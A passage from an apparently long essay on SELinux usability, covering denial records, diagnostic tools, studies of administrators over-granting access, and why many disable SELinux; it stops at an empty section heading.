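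Both sides have a point about duplication. The policy repeats only the accesses that a program's logic leads to, not the logic itself. But those accesses change when the logic does, so policy writers have the maintenance burden that Kofler complained about. The Insights fault ten years later was an example of this problem.

The way the faulty version got through supports the case for better checks. Grift (2014) reported that the change was meant for Rawhide, Fedora's development version, but landed in the wrong branch. He blamed too many branches, too many fixes and too much haste, and proposed that the policy team read one another's changes. Fedora's rules let the update through after three testers approved it, a threshold that Michael Schwendt, quoted in Jones (2014), considered too low. Schwendt also said the testers had failed, but Grift defended them, arguing that the changelog did not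 mention the change and that nobody would think to test a policy update by installing an unrelated package. The fault did not produce the usual denial records. As far as Grift could tell, it logged only a less familiar type of error message, which one of the testers noticed.

Grift also argued that a good SELinux configuration could limit the damage when some other component fails in this way, and that Kofler was really objecting to Fedora's default configuration. This is plausible, but it does not address Kofler's point that a machine without SELinux cannot suffer this kind of breakage. Review would make such faults rarer, but a mistake in a policy that covers the package manager can still stop the package manager from installing the fix.

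### SELinux or the software it confines?

In a 2007 debate about AppArmor, the alternative that Ubuntu uses, kernel developers argued over whether SELinux is itself complicated or merely reveals how complicated the software is. An AppArmor profile covers one program and lists the path names of the files it may use, along with any special privileges. AppArmor doesn't label files. Like SELinux's targeted policy, it leaves programs without a profile unconfined.

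Karl MacMillan, who preferred SELinux to AppArmor, held that the hard part of using either is knowing which accesses a program should have, and that the language for writing them down matters little. Wagner (2007), in *Re: AppArmor FAQ*, disagreed. He found SELinux's policy files "more or less inscrutable", and when SELinux caused a problem he often ended up turning it off because he couldn't understand what it was doing. He could imagine learning to modify an AppArmor profile after five minutes with the manual, though he conceded that he was speculating about its ease of use.

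Morris (2007) replied in the same thread that people disabled AppArmor too, and quoted a user who had done so to get a mail server to start. His better example was a profile that AppArmor's chief architect had used as a demonstration, which gave the mail client Thunderbird the privilege of changing its user identity. When someone asked why a mail client would need that, the architect could not say, because AppArmor's learning mode had recorded what the program did. The profile was readable, but that had not helped the architect decide whether the access was legitimate.

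Morris took this to show that the complexity lies in the underlying system and that SELinux exposes it. He compared the policy to assembly language, the lowest-level notation in which people write programs, and said that its designers never intended users to write it and that others should build simpler tools on top. That defends the design, but it does little to help an administrator like Wagner whose program has stopped working and who has only the low-level policy to look at.

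The moved web page shows that labels do add a difficulty of their own. A path-based profile that lets Apache read everything in `/var/www/html/` would also let it read the page the administrator moved there, because the page's path doesn't depend on where it was before. SELinux blocks the page because it still has the label from its earlier location, which she never chose and probably never saw. Red Hat's argument for labels may justify this difficulty, but it comes from SELinux and would exist however simple Apache was. `ntpd`, by contrast, would need much the same access under either system.

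The policies that distributions shipped offer some evidence for Wagner's side. On Ubuntu 8.04, Chen and colleagues counted the programs that a remote attacker could exploit, one at a time, to gain enough control to install a rootkit (software that hides an intruder deep in the system). With Unix permissions alone there were seven, all daemons running as root. With SELinux there were six, and with AppArmor three. Much of AppArmor's advantage came from daemons, such as the file-sharing server, that Ubuntu's AppArmor profiles confined and its SELinux policy did not. Ubuntu may have covered more daemons with AppArmor partly because its profiles are easier to write. But Ubuntu had also chosen AppArmor as the system it would support, and Fedora 8's SELinux policy gave tighter protection than Ubuntu's. The results therefore reflect where each distribution put its effort at least as much as the difference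 between labels and paths.

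## What an administrator sees when access is denied

The difficulty Wagner described in understanding what SELinux is doing starts with the on-screen error, which doesn't mention SELinux.

### From the kernel to the screen

In the earlier example, an administrator moved a web page out of her home directory. Before Apache opens the page, it requests the file's attributes, such as its size, from the kernel. The policy does not allow `httpd_t` to look up the attributes of a `user_home_t` file, so the kernel returns error number 13, which Linux programs display as "Permission denied". A failed Unix permission check produces the same number, so Apache cannot use it to show the administrator which check failed.

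What happens next depends on how the program's developers chose to handle the denial. Apache sends the visitor a page headed "Forbidden" and, for this kind of failure, writes in its own error log that access failed "because search permissions are missing on a component of the path". Without SELinux that is a fair inference, because Unix permissions stop a program from looking up a file's attributes only when the program lacks search permission on a directory above the file. With SELinux it can be wrong, as it is here. An administrator who believes the message will check the directory permissions and find nothing wrong, and she may loosen them anyway.

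### The denial record

SELinux's own account of the event goes somewhere else, normally to the file `/var/log/audit/audit.log`, which only root can read. An administrator who suspects SELinux can fetch recent entries with `ausearch -m AVC -ts recent`. The entry for the moved page would look roughly like this, on a single line:

```
type=AVC msg=audit(1718020800.412:731): avc: denied { getattr }
for pid=3120 comm="httpd" path="/var/www/html/notice.html"
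dev="dm-0" ino=90417
scontext=system_u:system_r:httpd_t:s0
tcontext=unconfined_u:object_r:user_home_t:s0
tclass=file permissive=0
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `type=AVC` | A decision by SELinux (AVC stands for access vector cache, the kernel's store of recent decisions) |
| `audit(1718020800.412:731)` | The time, in seconds since the start of 1970, and a serial number for the event |
| `denied { getattr }` | The operation SELinux refused, here looking up the file's attributes |
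| `pid`, `comm` | The process number and the name of the program |
| `path`, `dev`, `ino` | The file, the disk it is on, and its number on that disk |
| `scontext` | The label of the program that asked (the source) |
| `tcontext` | The label of the file it asked for (the target) |
| `tclass` | The class of the target, here a regular file |
| `permissive=0` | SELinux enforced the denial and did not merely log it |

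Another entry with the same serial number usually records the system call, including the program's full path and the exit value -13, which is the "Permission denied" error that Apache received.

This record is useful to someone who knows the policy because it identifies the program, the operation and the file. Someone who doesn't know the policy has to notice without help that `user_home_t` is an odd type for a file in `/var/www/html/`. The record doesn't include the label that the policy prescribes for that location or mention that the file was moved.

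The record doesn't name the rule that caused the denial either, and this is harder to fix. When an Apache setting blocks a visitor, an error message could quote the line in the configuration file responsible. SELinux denies by default, so the cause is usually that no rule allows the access. Any explanation is therefore a guess about whether the missing piece is a rule, a boolean or the right label.

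### Denials that leave no record

Sometimes the administrator looks in the right log and finds nothing, because the policy contains a `dontaudit` rule, which leaves a denial in force but keeps it out of the log. Policy writers add these rules because programs often try things they can do without, and logging every such denial would make the important entries hard to find. For example, a daemon might look for a settings file in root's home directory, be denied access, and carry on with its defaults.

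Suppose an administrator has put a settings file in that directory on purpose. The daemon ignores it and the log is empty, so she reasonably concludes that SELinux isn't involved. If she tries permissive mode anyway, the daemon reads the file and works, but the log stays empty because `dontaudit` rules also apply in permissive mode. She now knows that SELinux was the cause but not what to change, and her machine works with enforcement off.

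Running `semodule -DB` rebuilds the policy without its `dontaudit` rules, so the log shows the hidden denials along with all the harmless ones. `semodule -B` restores the rules. This works well enough, but only for people who already suspect that the log is incomplete.

### Tools that explain the record

SELinux's developers have long supplied programs that explain denial records. The simplest, `audit2why`, compares a record with the policy and reports why access was denied, for example because a rule is missing or a boolean is off. It uses the types in the record and doesn't check whether the file has the right type. For the moved page, its standard message would therefore describe a boolean such as `httpd_read_user_content` as set incorrectly, although only the label is wrong.

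Setroubleshoot, a background service that Red Hat's distributions offer, explains denials more clearly. It passes each denial to a set of plugins, each of which recognises one familiar pattern. One plugin compares the file's label with the label that the policy prescribes for its location. The administrator sees a sentence in ordinary English on the desktop or in the system log, and can run `sealert` to get the full analysis with suggested commands. Red Hat's browser-based server console shows the same analysis. On a minimal server installation, the administrator usually has to install the service first.

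In de Jager's bug report, this tool rightly ranked restoring the label above the boolean, with scores of 92.2 and 7.83. Each plugin has a fixed weight chosen by its author. The program calculates that weight as a percentage of the total for all the plugins that matched, then adds half a point. Weights of 100, 8 and 1 reproduce de Jager's numbers. A score of 92.2 therefore doesn't mean that the suggestion has been right 92% of the time, and the scores don't account for how much extra access a suggestion would grant.

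No published experiment seems to compare administrators who have setroubleshoot with administrators who don't. The evidence on whether explanations help comes from other software.

### 486 denials in the wild

The main field study is *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu and colleagues, 2017). It examines cases from administrators' forums and mailing lists in which a system denied someone access and an administrator tried to fix the problem. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study of similar material, gives the sample size as 486 cases. The cases cover server software in general, not SELinux in particular.

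In 38.1% of the cases, the administrator's fix granted more access than it should have. That would be about 185 cases if the percentage covers the whole sample. Xu and colleagues traced many of these over-grants to trial and error, in which the administrator changes a setting, retries the request, and changes something else if it still fails. The retry tests only whether the wanted access now works, so a change that opens a file to everybody passes just as well as one that opens it to a single user. The mistake is also unlikely to be reported later, because people hardly ever complain about access they shouldn't have, only about access they lack.

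Xu and colleagues argue that a fundamental reason administrators guess is the lack of adequate feedback. Their survey of access-denied messages found many systems that could have provided it but did not. The conference slides for *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) report that 87.0% of the administrators in Xu and colleagues' study checked the logs and 1.6% looked at source code, so almost none of them found in the code what developers had left out of the logs.

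The 38.1% comes from forum threads, so it is not the error rate for denials in general. People go to a forum when they are stuck, so the sample leaves out the cases administrators solved quickly. Those fixes may be safer because the administrator understood the problem, or less safe because an administrator who opens everything at once doesn't need a forum. Judging a fix from a forum thread also means guessing what the organisation wanted to protect. The figure does show that over-granting is common in hard cases, and a puzzled SELinux user is likely to have one.

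### SecLog: better messages

Shen and colleagues begin with an example from vsftpd, a file-transfer server. A user couldn't download a video, and the log showed only "Permission denied". The administrator opened the file to every account on the machine, then changed its owner, then removed the list that limited who could log in. None of this helped, because the server's `deny_file` setting blocked certain file names, including the video's.

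To see how typical this was, the team examined the source code of five servers and found the places where each refuses access. The table shows the share of those places that log nothing in normal operation and, among the messages that do exist, how many omit the requester, the requested action, or its target.

| Server | No message | Omits who | Omits the action | Omits the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
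| Apache (web) | 35.4% | 88.7% | 21.7% | 15.7% |
| PostgreSQL (database) | 22.2% | 73.5% | 64.7% | 28.6% |
| vsftpd (file transfer) | 14.1% | 96.7% | 32.7% | 75.4% |
| ProFTPD (file transfer) | 43.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| NFS-Ganesha (shared files) | 64.7% | 37.5% | 0% | 25.0% |

In 70.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the server, the function that made the access check already had the missing information, so the developer could have printed it with little effort.

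The team's tool, SecLog, finds these gaps automatically. Developers mark the functions in their program that check access. SecLog finds every call to them, follows the result to see whether a denial leads to a log message, and works backwards from the denial to the variables that determined it. It then lists the variables worth printing, and the developer writes the message. Across ten servers, it added 380 messages and added detail to 550 existing ones. The team sent 114 of these improvements to the servers' developers, who had accepted 70 by the time of publication.

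In a user study of SecLog, 32 system administrators worked on real access problems, three from vsftpd and three from PostgreSQL. Some saw the original log messages and others saw messages improved by SecLog, with everything else the same. The administrators made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with the improved messages. The improved messages also reduced diagnosis time by 64.2% on average.

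The effect is large, and the design isolates the message as its cause. But the study covers only two programs, and the researchers picked the problems and built the tool. The result shows how much difference a message can make when it names the setting responsible.

This result doesn't fit SELinux well. By the table's standard, SELinux's denial record is better than most of the servers' messages, since it always gives the program, the operation and the target. The improved vsftpd message added the name of the setting to change, but a missing SELinux rule has no name to print. The better messages can also mislead. SecLog found that Cherokee, a web server, gave no message when it couldn't open a directory of settings, and Cherokee's developers accepted a patch. The new message includes the instruction "check the server user and file permissions", which wouldn't help if SELinux had blocked the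 directory, because both would be correct.

### Multiview: a list of possible repairs

The same three researchers built a second tool because they believed that one denial often has several repairs and that administrators tend to see only some of them. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) gives the example of Alice, a graduate student who has volunteered to help with admissions and cannot open the 2021 applications. Adding her to the staff group or opening the whole applications folder to her would work. The narrowest repair is a new rule covering only the 2021 subfolder, but it takes more typing.

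Multiview works on a copy of the system. It switches off the access checks of one component at a time, such as the web server's own rules and then the file permissions, and retries the failed request to find which component blocked it. It then does the same with individual rules to find the ones that block the request. Next, it tries changes to those rules that would let the request through, and discards any change that grants more access than another of the same kind. Finally, it replays a range of requests against each remaining option to show who else would gain access, and the administrator chooses from the list.

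*Automatic Methods to Enhance Server Systems in Access Control Diagnosis* (Shen, 2022), the dissertation behind both tools, describes the user study, which had 20 participants, 11 professionals and nine computer-science graduate students. Each participant worked through a warm-up and five problems in random order. They had Multiview's report for some problems and not for others, so that ten people worked on each problem with the report and ten without it. They also had the logs, the configuration and a search engine, and up to 30 minutes per problem. A security expert who had seen the problems judged each fix.

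| Problem | Insecure fixes without the report | With the report |
|---|---|---|
| User not in the file's Unix group | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Server may not pass through a directory | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| User not in the right group in the server's settings | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Address wrongly on a blocklist | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Settings combine conditions wrongly | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The totals are 22 of 50 and 1 of 50, which match the published 44.0% and 2.0%. Diagnosis time fell by 62.0%.

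In the directory problem, Apache's message that search permissions were missing on a component of the path was informative and, this time, true. Three participants pasted it into a search engine, found a forum post, and copied a command that let every user on the machine pass through all the directories concerned. They granted too much access because the message didn't specify which directory needed the change or how small the change could be. With the moved page, the same search would turn up the same command, which would loosen the permissions without getting the page served.

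Only one participant who had the report made an insecure fix. He added the student to the admissions officers' group, which can also read financial records. He had skipped the part of the report that listed the consequences.

With ten people per cell and a single judge, the percentages for individual problems are rough, but the gap between 22 and 1 is too wide for that to matter much. A more serious limit is that the study used only kinds of problems that Multiview can analyse, and SELinux denials weren't among them. Shen reports an earlier round of testing in which the researchers collected access problems with Apache, the web server Nginx and vsftpd from forums and mailing lists, and reproduced 64. Multiview diagnosed 45 of these, and 11 of the 19 it couldn't diagnose involved SELinux. In the published version, Multiview diagnosed 89 of 112 cases in eight systems.

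Those 11 cases, 17% of the problems the team could reproduce, are a rare hint of how often SELinux causes an ordinary "permission denied" on a server. The true share could be higher or lower, because the researchers kept only threads with an accepted answer and a cause they could recreate. Still, an administrator who either rules out SELinux without checking or blames it first will be wrong fairly often.

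Shen suggests connecting Multiview to `audit2allow`, a companion of `audit2why` that writes rules permitting the actions SELinux has logged as blocked. Multiview could then generate a rule to allow the denied request. It would still lack the comparison of alternatives that accounted for the difference in the user study, unless someone also programmed it to compare adding a rule with correcting a label.

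All three studies come from Yuanyuan Zhou's research group at the University of California, San Diego, and no other group appears to have repeated them.

### Work since 2025

Newer research has mostly looked at what happens before or after a denial. Xiang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), also from Zhou's group, examine what happens after the repair. They write in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* that changes to access settings often go untested, or that administrators test them by hand as they see fit. If an administrator grants too much access and doesn't notice, a second check is therefore unlikely.

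Busch and colleagues studied 316 questions about hardening (tightening a system's security) posted on Stack Exchange between 2017 and 2023. Of these, 88 (27.8%) were about access control, including 51 about access control in operating systems. Access control also accounted for 60% of a small group of questions that rested on a faulty assumption. As of June 2023, 122 of the 316 questions had no answer, and only 96 had an answer the questioner had accepted. The researchers warn against treating their counts as statistics. They also searched for posts about hardening, so their sample would include few people who only wanted a blocked program to run. Still, administrators turn to these forums when the log doesn't give them the help they need, and this evidence suggests they often don't get an answer there either.

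Many of those administrators can now paste the denial record into a language model instead. A model can turn the fields into English, which helps someone who has never seen a type. There seems to be no published trial of whether administrators who do this over-grant less. One reason for caution is that earlier tools also learned from past repairs, and Shen and colleagues note that one of them proposed giving every user full privileges because many of the repairs in its history were unsafe. They also found a forum thread on an Apache denial in which the top-voted answer was to disable Apache's access control. A model trained on such threads may repeat their advice, and the record alone won't correct it, because it doesn't show whether the owner meant the file to be public. The administrator knows this, but the tool has to guess unless it asks her.

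## The possible repairs, and why the broadest one is chosen

Once an administrator knows that SELinux blocked access to the moved web page, she can choose from at least six repairs, from correcting the label on one file to switching SELinux off for the whole machine. The table lists them from narrowest to broadest. The times are estimates based on the number of steps, because nobody seems to have timed the repairs.

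| Repair | What she must know | Time | Does it work? | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the label | That the label is wrong for the location | Seconds, after diagnosis | Only if the label is at fault | One file, to the programs meant to use it |
| Turn on a boolean | Which switch fits the case | A minute or two, after diagnosis | Only if the policy's writers foresaw the case | Everything the switch covers |
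| Add a rule generated from the log | Whether the program should have the access | Minutes, often over several rounds | Usually, in the end | Every object of that type, to that domain |
| Make the domain permissive | Which domain the blocked program runs in | Seconds | Yes, if she picks the right domain | Whatever Unix permissions allow that domain |
| Make the host permissive | Nothing | Seconds | Yes, if SELinux is the cause | Whatever Unix permissions allow any program |
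| Disable SELinux | Nothing | One restart | Yes, if SELinux is the cause | The same, with no denial records or new labels |

### Labels and booleans

Red Hat's *Troubleshooting problems related to SELinux* advises administrators to check the label first. It says the second most common cause of these problems is that someone changed a service's configuration and forgot to adjust SELinux's settings to match.

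The moved page needs only `restorecon`, because the policy already prescribes the right type for files in `/var/www/html/`. A small change to the example makes the repair harder. Suppose the administrator keeps her site in `/srv/myweb/` instead. Files there take the type `var_t`, which Apache may not read, and `restorecon` alone won't help because `var_t` is what the policy prescribes for that location. She first has to change the prescription:

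`semanage fcontext -a -t httpd_sys_content_t "/srv/myweb(/.*)?"`

Then she runs `restorecon` on the directory. To write the `semanage` command, she needs the type's name and a pattern matching every file under the directory, and she could run websites for years without learning either. Similarly, if she sets Apache to listen on port 9876, Apache won't start until she gives the port the type `http_port_t` with another `semanage` command.

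Booleans are easier to use but harder to find. In Red Hat's example, searching the list for "ftp" returns seven Booleans, among them `ftpd_use_nfs`, `ftpd_connect_db` and `ftpd_full_access`. The list shows only their names and settings. To see what each one does, an administrator has to install another package and run a different command. An administrator who is in a hurry and sees only the names has a good reason to pick `ftpd_full_access`.

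### Rules written from the log

If neither a label nor a boolean solves the problem, `audit2allow` can turn the denial record into a new rule. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* demonstrates this with `certwatch`, a program that warns about expiring certificates. SELinux had stopped it from writing to a directory named `cache`, which had the type `var_t`. The tool produced this rule:

`allow certwatch_t var_t:dir write;`

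The rule covers every directory of type `var_t`, including `/srv`, not just `cache`. Red Hat tells readers not to use the example on a production system.

The rule may also be too narrow to work. Creating something in a directory takes several permissions, and an enforcing kernel stops at the first one missing, so the log shows only that one. The tool's manual page, *audit2allow* (Srivastava and Walsh, 2010), describes its rules only as ones that "might" have let the operation succeed. For the moved page, the first record shows only the lookup of the file's attributes. After the administrator permits that, SELinux can still refuse to let Apache read or open the file, and each refusal requires another rule. Permissive mode would log all the denials in one pass, so even an administrator who wants a narrow rule has a reason to turn enforcement off for a while.

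After those rounds, she has a rule that lets `httpd_t` read any file of type `user_home_t`, the type of ordinary files in home directories. Rules about the directories may still keep Apache from reaching some of these files, but the files' labels no longer protect them. The manual page warns against blindly installing the tool's "sometimes broad changes" and suggests defining a new type instead, which takes more skill. CentOS's *Minor Customizations of the Existing Policy*, written for version 4, says the effect of such rules on security is impossible to predict and warns that, at worst, they effectively end a daemon's confinement.

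Setroubleshoot offers a generated rule as its last suggestion for a mislabelled web page, with a confidence score of 1.41. The command it prints has a further problem:

`ausearch -c 'httpd' --raw | audit2allow -M my-httpd`

This collects every record in the log for programs named `httpd`, not only the one for the page. If SELinux had blocked an intruder's attempt the week before to make Apache read something else, the new module would permit that too. Red Hat notes that a program requesting major privileges may be compromised.

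Red Hat's advice on custom rules is also hard to follow. Its current guide recommends `audit2allow` when the policy lacks a rule that a working program needs. A few paragraphs later, it advises administrators not to write their own rules, because Red Hat's production support doesn't cover them, and to ask about consulting services if they are not experts. The guide places no such restriction on permissive mode, so a customer who depends on support may feel safer with that broader repair.

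### Turning enforcement off

To make one domain permissive, the administrator needs only the domain's name, which is in the denial record. The repair won't work if she picks the wrong domain, which can happen because a script that Apache starts may run in its own domain. The exemption might also last longer than she expects, because the system stores it as a policy module that survives a restart, while the effect of `setenforce 0` does not. `getenforce` still returns `Enforcing`, so a colleague who checks the machine that way won't notice the exemption.

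`setenforce 0` requires no knowledge of types, domains or the policy, and it is part of Red Hat's own procedure for diagnosing denials. When the log searches find nothing, Red Hat tells the administrator to switch to permissive mode and try again. If the problem persists, something other than SELinux is responsible. If the page now loads, the administrator has found the cause and restored the service with the same command. Red Hat's steps end there, without a `setenforce 1` to re-enable enforcement. A reader of the Linux news site LWN, tialaramex, commented on Corbet (2023), *Disabling SELinux's runtime disable*, and recommended going back to such machines later, because somebody has often fixed the real problem by then and enforcement can be turned back on.

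Disabling SELinux requires a restart and does no more to unblock a program than permissive mode does. Red Hat's *Permanent Changes in SELinux States and Modes* strongly recommends permissive mode instead. But in the Smolt data from December 2008, about three times as many hosts had SELinux disabled as had it in permissive mode. Some administrators may have wanted to stop the denial records as well, or followed instructions to disable SELinux before installing anything.

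### Why the broadest repair wins

Trying a narrow repair first almost never saves time. Suppose the broad repair takes *b* minutes and always works, while diagnosing the denial and making the narrow repair takes *d* minutes and works with probability *p*. An administrator who tries the narrow repair first and uses the broad one if it fails spends *d* + (1 − *p*)*b* minutes on average, which is less than *b* only if *d* is less than *pb*. If `setenforce 0` takes half a minute and her diagnosis is right nine times in ten, she would have to finish the narrow repair in under 27 seconds. Better tools can raise *p* and lower *d*, but they can't do much to raise *b*.

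So the case for the narrow repair has to rest on security, whose benefits arrive late or not at all. Users complain within minutes when a website goes down, but administrators may not notice excess access until someone exploits it, as Shen and colleagues point out. The loss then often falls on other people, such as the users whose files the intruder reads or the administrator who has since taken over the machine. Xu and colleagues found over-grants in 38.1% of the cases they examined, which fits this pattern.

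Learning takes time as well. SUSE's *Troubleshooting SELinux* (2025), a guide to resolving denials without weakening security, lists a reading time of about 30 minutes. An administrator who meets several denials a month will soon save that much time, but one who meets a single denial a year may have forgotten most of the guide by the next. Corbet writes that many administrators have disabled SELinux for almost as long as distributions have enabled it because, for many people, getting it to let a task proceed is not worth the trouble.

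### What operators report

Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*, asked administrators about their mistakes. They interviewed six by online chat and used the answers to design a survey. It ran for 30 days in mid-2017 and yielded 221 usable responses, almost half from Germany. One interviewee, a database team lead, said of new systems that "getting it working is usually more important than figuring out which switches are there". Another described online tutorials that tell readers to run `chmod -Rv 0777 ./`. This command, the counterpart of `setenforce 0` for ordinary Unix permissions, gives everyone full access to a directory and everything in it.

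Of the 221 respondents, 196 admitted to at least one of twelve kinds of misconfiguration, and 68 said that one of their own misconfigurations had led to a security incident. Most of those who had made such mistakes therefore knew of no harm from them. That matches the delay in the argument above, although some incidents must have gone undetected.

The most common personal and organisational factors were lack of knowledge (78.7%), sole responsibility for a system (76.9%), lack of experience (75.6%) and insufficient quality assurance (73.3%). Each percentage is the share of operators who had ever encountered a misconfiguration with that factor behind it, not the share of misconfigurations it caused. The list of twelve doesn't name SELinux, but it includes "missing hardening", which would cover disabling it.

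Indifference doesn't seem to be the explanation. Of the 221 operators, 211 agreed or strongly agreed that they felt responsible for keeping their operations secure. That statement is easy to agree with, but they gave less flattering answers elsewhere, and only 26 agreed that their company budgeted for mistakes. More experienced operators also trusted their tools less. Asked whether they trusted all their tools and equipment, operators in their first year averaged 0.40 on a scale from −2 to +2, and those with more than 20 years averaged −1.03. The researchers suspect that people who distrust a tool may deploy it badly or look for ways around it. If so, experience could make an administrator better at repairing denials but less willing to do it.

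*Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) describes a different obstacle, based on 11 interviews with 13 administrators at five organisations. The people who decided who should have access were usually not the people who could change the settings. Those who could change them said their biggest difficulty was knowing what to change and when. An administrator repairing a colleague's website may be in the same position, able to grant Apache any access but unsure which files the colleague meant to publish.

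Exceptions caused trouble even in groups that communicated policy changes well. Ralf, a network administrator in the study, said his memory was the most complete documentation his organisation had. Fred shared a file system with about ten other people who could change its permissions, and he no longer tried to understand its current state before making a change. In organisations like these, a permissive domain could easily stay in place for years because nobody remembers who set it or why. But eight of the 11 interviews were about doors and keys, and none took place at a commercial company, so the study is better evidence of what the problem looks like than of how common it is.

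### The compliance budget

Research on office workers suggests that the total number of demands matters, as well as the burden of each one. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) proposed that people weigh the burdens and benefits to themselves of following security rules, and comply up to a certain point, after which compliance falls. It proposed that organisations manage this willingness like a financial budget, so managers should use it where compliance matters most.

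On this view, each false denial uses up some of an administrator's patience, as do password rules, forms and every other security measure at work. This would explain why someone who has properly repaired ten denials disables SELinux at the eleventh, even if the eleventh is easy to repair. It would also explain why she doesn't just repair that one, since disabling SELinux prevents all later denials. The model doesn't specify how many denials lead to this, and no published study seems to have tested it on SELinux.

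SELinux also differs from most of the rules that such research covers. An employee can ignore a rule against sharing passwords, but SELinux stops a program from doing what its policy denies. Only people who can change the mode can choose whether to comply, and on a Linux server those are the administrators. Ordinary users it blocks have to find another route or ask an administrator for help.

Later work from the same university, University College London, moved further from relying on orders. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) criticises organisations that still manage security by forbidding behaviour and punishing people who don't comply. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), a post on the university's security blog, Bentham's Gaze, starts from the finding that employees may not adopt the behaviour that policies and training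 prescribe, and uses economics to look at how organisations can support them instead. For SELinux, this suggests making the narrow repair easier before blaming administrators for choosing the broad one.

### Getting back to enforcing

While SELinux is disabled, new files get no labels, and each service the administrator adds or moves goes untested against the policy.

To turn SELinux back on, she sets permissive mode and schedules a relabel with `fixfiles -F onboot`, which creates a file that triggers the relabel at the next startup. Red Hat's *Enabling SELinux on systems that previously had it disabled* advises restarting with the kernel option `enforcing=0`, so that unlabelled files can't stop the machine from starting before it has relabelled them. The relabel then covers the whole file system, the chore that Kreuter thought some Fedora users had never found time for.

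More work remains after relabelling. A website that she set up in `/srv/myweb/` while SELinux was off now gets the type `var_t`, and Apache would lose access to it under enforcement. She has to find this in the log and fix it, along with every other unusual directory, port and program added in that time. She has to deal with these denials all at once, on a machine that people depend on, whereas with SELinux on she would have met them one at a time, while she still remembered what she had changed. The work grows with each month that SELinux stays off, which is why a decision to disable it temporarily tends to become permanent.

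Permissive mode has a weaker version of this effect. Files still get labels, but Red Hat warns that users and processes may label them wrongly, and no failure alerts anyone to the mistake. An administrator who leaves a host permissive for a year can return to enforcing mode without relabeling every file, but will probably see some denials.

### The kernel loses an off switch

Until 2023, a program could also disable SELinux by writing to `/sys/fs/selinux/disable` during startup, before the kernel loaded a policy. SELinux then stayed off until the next restart. The line `SELINUX=disabled` in the configuration file worked this way. Developers had added the switch for machines whose startup software made it hard to pass options to the kernel.

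The kernel's developers deprecated run-time disabling of SELinux in version 5.6, in 2020. From version 5.19, using it caused a five-second delay, which rose to 15 seconds in version 6.2. Corbet describes the longer delay as a hint for those who had missed the earlier ones. Phoronix's *SELinux In Linux 6.4 Removes Run-Time Disabling Support* reports that version 6.4 removed the feature.

The main reason, according to Moore, who wrote the patch, was protection against attackers. The kernel keeps a table of the functions it calls to get a decision from SELinux and other security modules. When SELinux could be removed after startup had begun, this table had to stay writable, so an attacker who could write to kernel memory could alter it and skip the checks. Without that option, the kernel can make the table read-only once it has started. Corbet adds that any off switch on a locked-down system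 is a possible point of failure.

Moore reported that in several years of deprecation only one person had mentioned a visible problem, on a test system, and that the startup option `selinux=0` had solved it. This doesn't mean that few people disable SELinux, because the configuration line that disables it still appears to work, as Fedora's *Remove support for SELinux runtime disable* (2020) explains. The kernel starts SELinux but loads no policy, so it checks nothing, and other programs report it as disabled. One of Corbet's readers called the removal hostile to users, and another replied that anyone who could have used the switch could also prevent a policy from loading. The change made attacks harder for intruders, but it gave administrators no new reason to keep SELinux on, since `selinux=0` and `setenforce 0` still work.

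### Is performance the real reason?

SELinux also takes processor time, and an administrator might disable it for speed rather than because of denials. *A Comparative Analysis of Linux Mandatory Access Control Policy Enforcement Mechanisms* (Brimhall, Garrard and colleagues, 2023) cites overheads of up to 33%, and typically 10–20%, on microbenchmarks, which time one small operation repeatedly. These figures come from the work the paper also cites for SELinux's release in 2001. The paper adds that some workloads cannot tolerate even 1%.

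That comparison exaggerates the slowdown, because most programs spend only part of their time on operations that SELinux checks. If a program spends 5% of its time on them and SELinux makes them 20% slower, the whole program slows by 1%. A program that does little except open files would slow down far more.

The researchers' own measurements compare SELinux with BPF, a newer way of attaching security rules to the kernel. On a small rented server, they timed opening a network connection, running a program with its owner's privileges, and tracing another process. The two systems differed by 12 to 92 microseconds per decision. The paper concludes that BPF would save 12 to 92 seconds per million decisions, but SELinux was faster in three of the 12 comparisons. The team didn't test a machine with neither system, so the results can't show what an administrator gains by disabling SELinux.

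Administrators' use of permissive mode also counts against speed as the main reason. In that mode the kernel still checks every request and writes log records, so an administrator who wanted a faster machine would gain nothing by switching to it with `setenforce 0`. Speed could explain only the hosts where SELinux is disabled, and Corbet doesn't mention it in his account of why people turn SELinux off. It is probably a real reason on some heavily loaded systems and an excuse on others.

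### When switching it off is reasonable

Some administrators have good reasons to do without SELinux. An intruder gains little from a disposable test machine that holds no data and accepts no outside connections. On a server that runs one service, the most valuable data may be what that service has to read, and the policy can't keep it from an intruder who takes the service over. If the most important program runs unconfined, the administrator may get denials from the other services and no protection for that program. SELinux also adds work across a fleet. A reader of Corbet's article who manages several distributions complained that SELinux and AppArmor made him adjust for the same differences in paths and names in three or more places instead of one.

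Sometimes a false denial does more harm than an intrusion. In the same discussion, readers argued about whether a hospital's system should fail open, giving staff access to records when it fails, or fail closed. One replied that leaked medical records can also get people killed, and that in an emergency staff follow a set procedure and have no time to read the records. Another thought that lost access would cause more deaths than leaks. Neither had figures, but a hospital and a bank could reasonably choose differently.

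Most of these arguments justify exempting one program, and a permissive domain does that while the rest of the machine stays confined. Even on a server that runs a single service, the policy limits what an intruder can do next. For example, it doesn't let Apache connect to a database over the network by default, until an administrator turns on a boolean. SELinux can also make up for an administrator's mistakes. If she forgets to restrict which machines may send updates to her name server, Red Hat says the default policy still stops those updates from changing its zone files, the records it serves. Test machines need protection least, but faults that developers miss with SELinux off reach users who have it on.

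A machine's threat model also tends to change more often than its SELinux setting. Someone may put the test machine into production, or add customer data to a server that had none. Returning to enforcing mode then means a relabel, a risky restart and dealing with all the denials that the administrator avoided by disabling SELinux.

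## What the controlled experiments found

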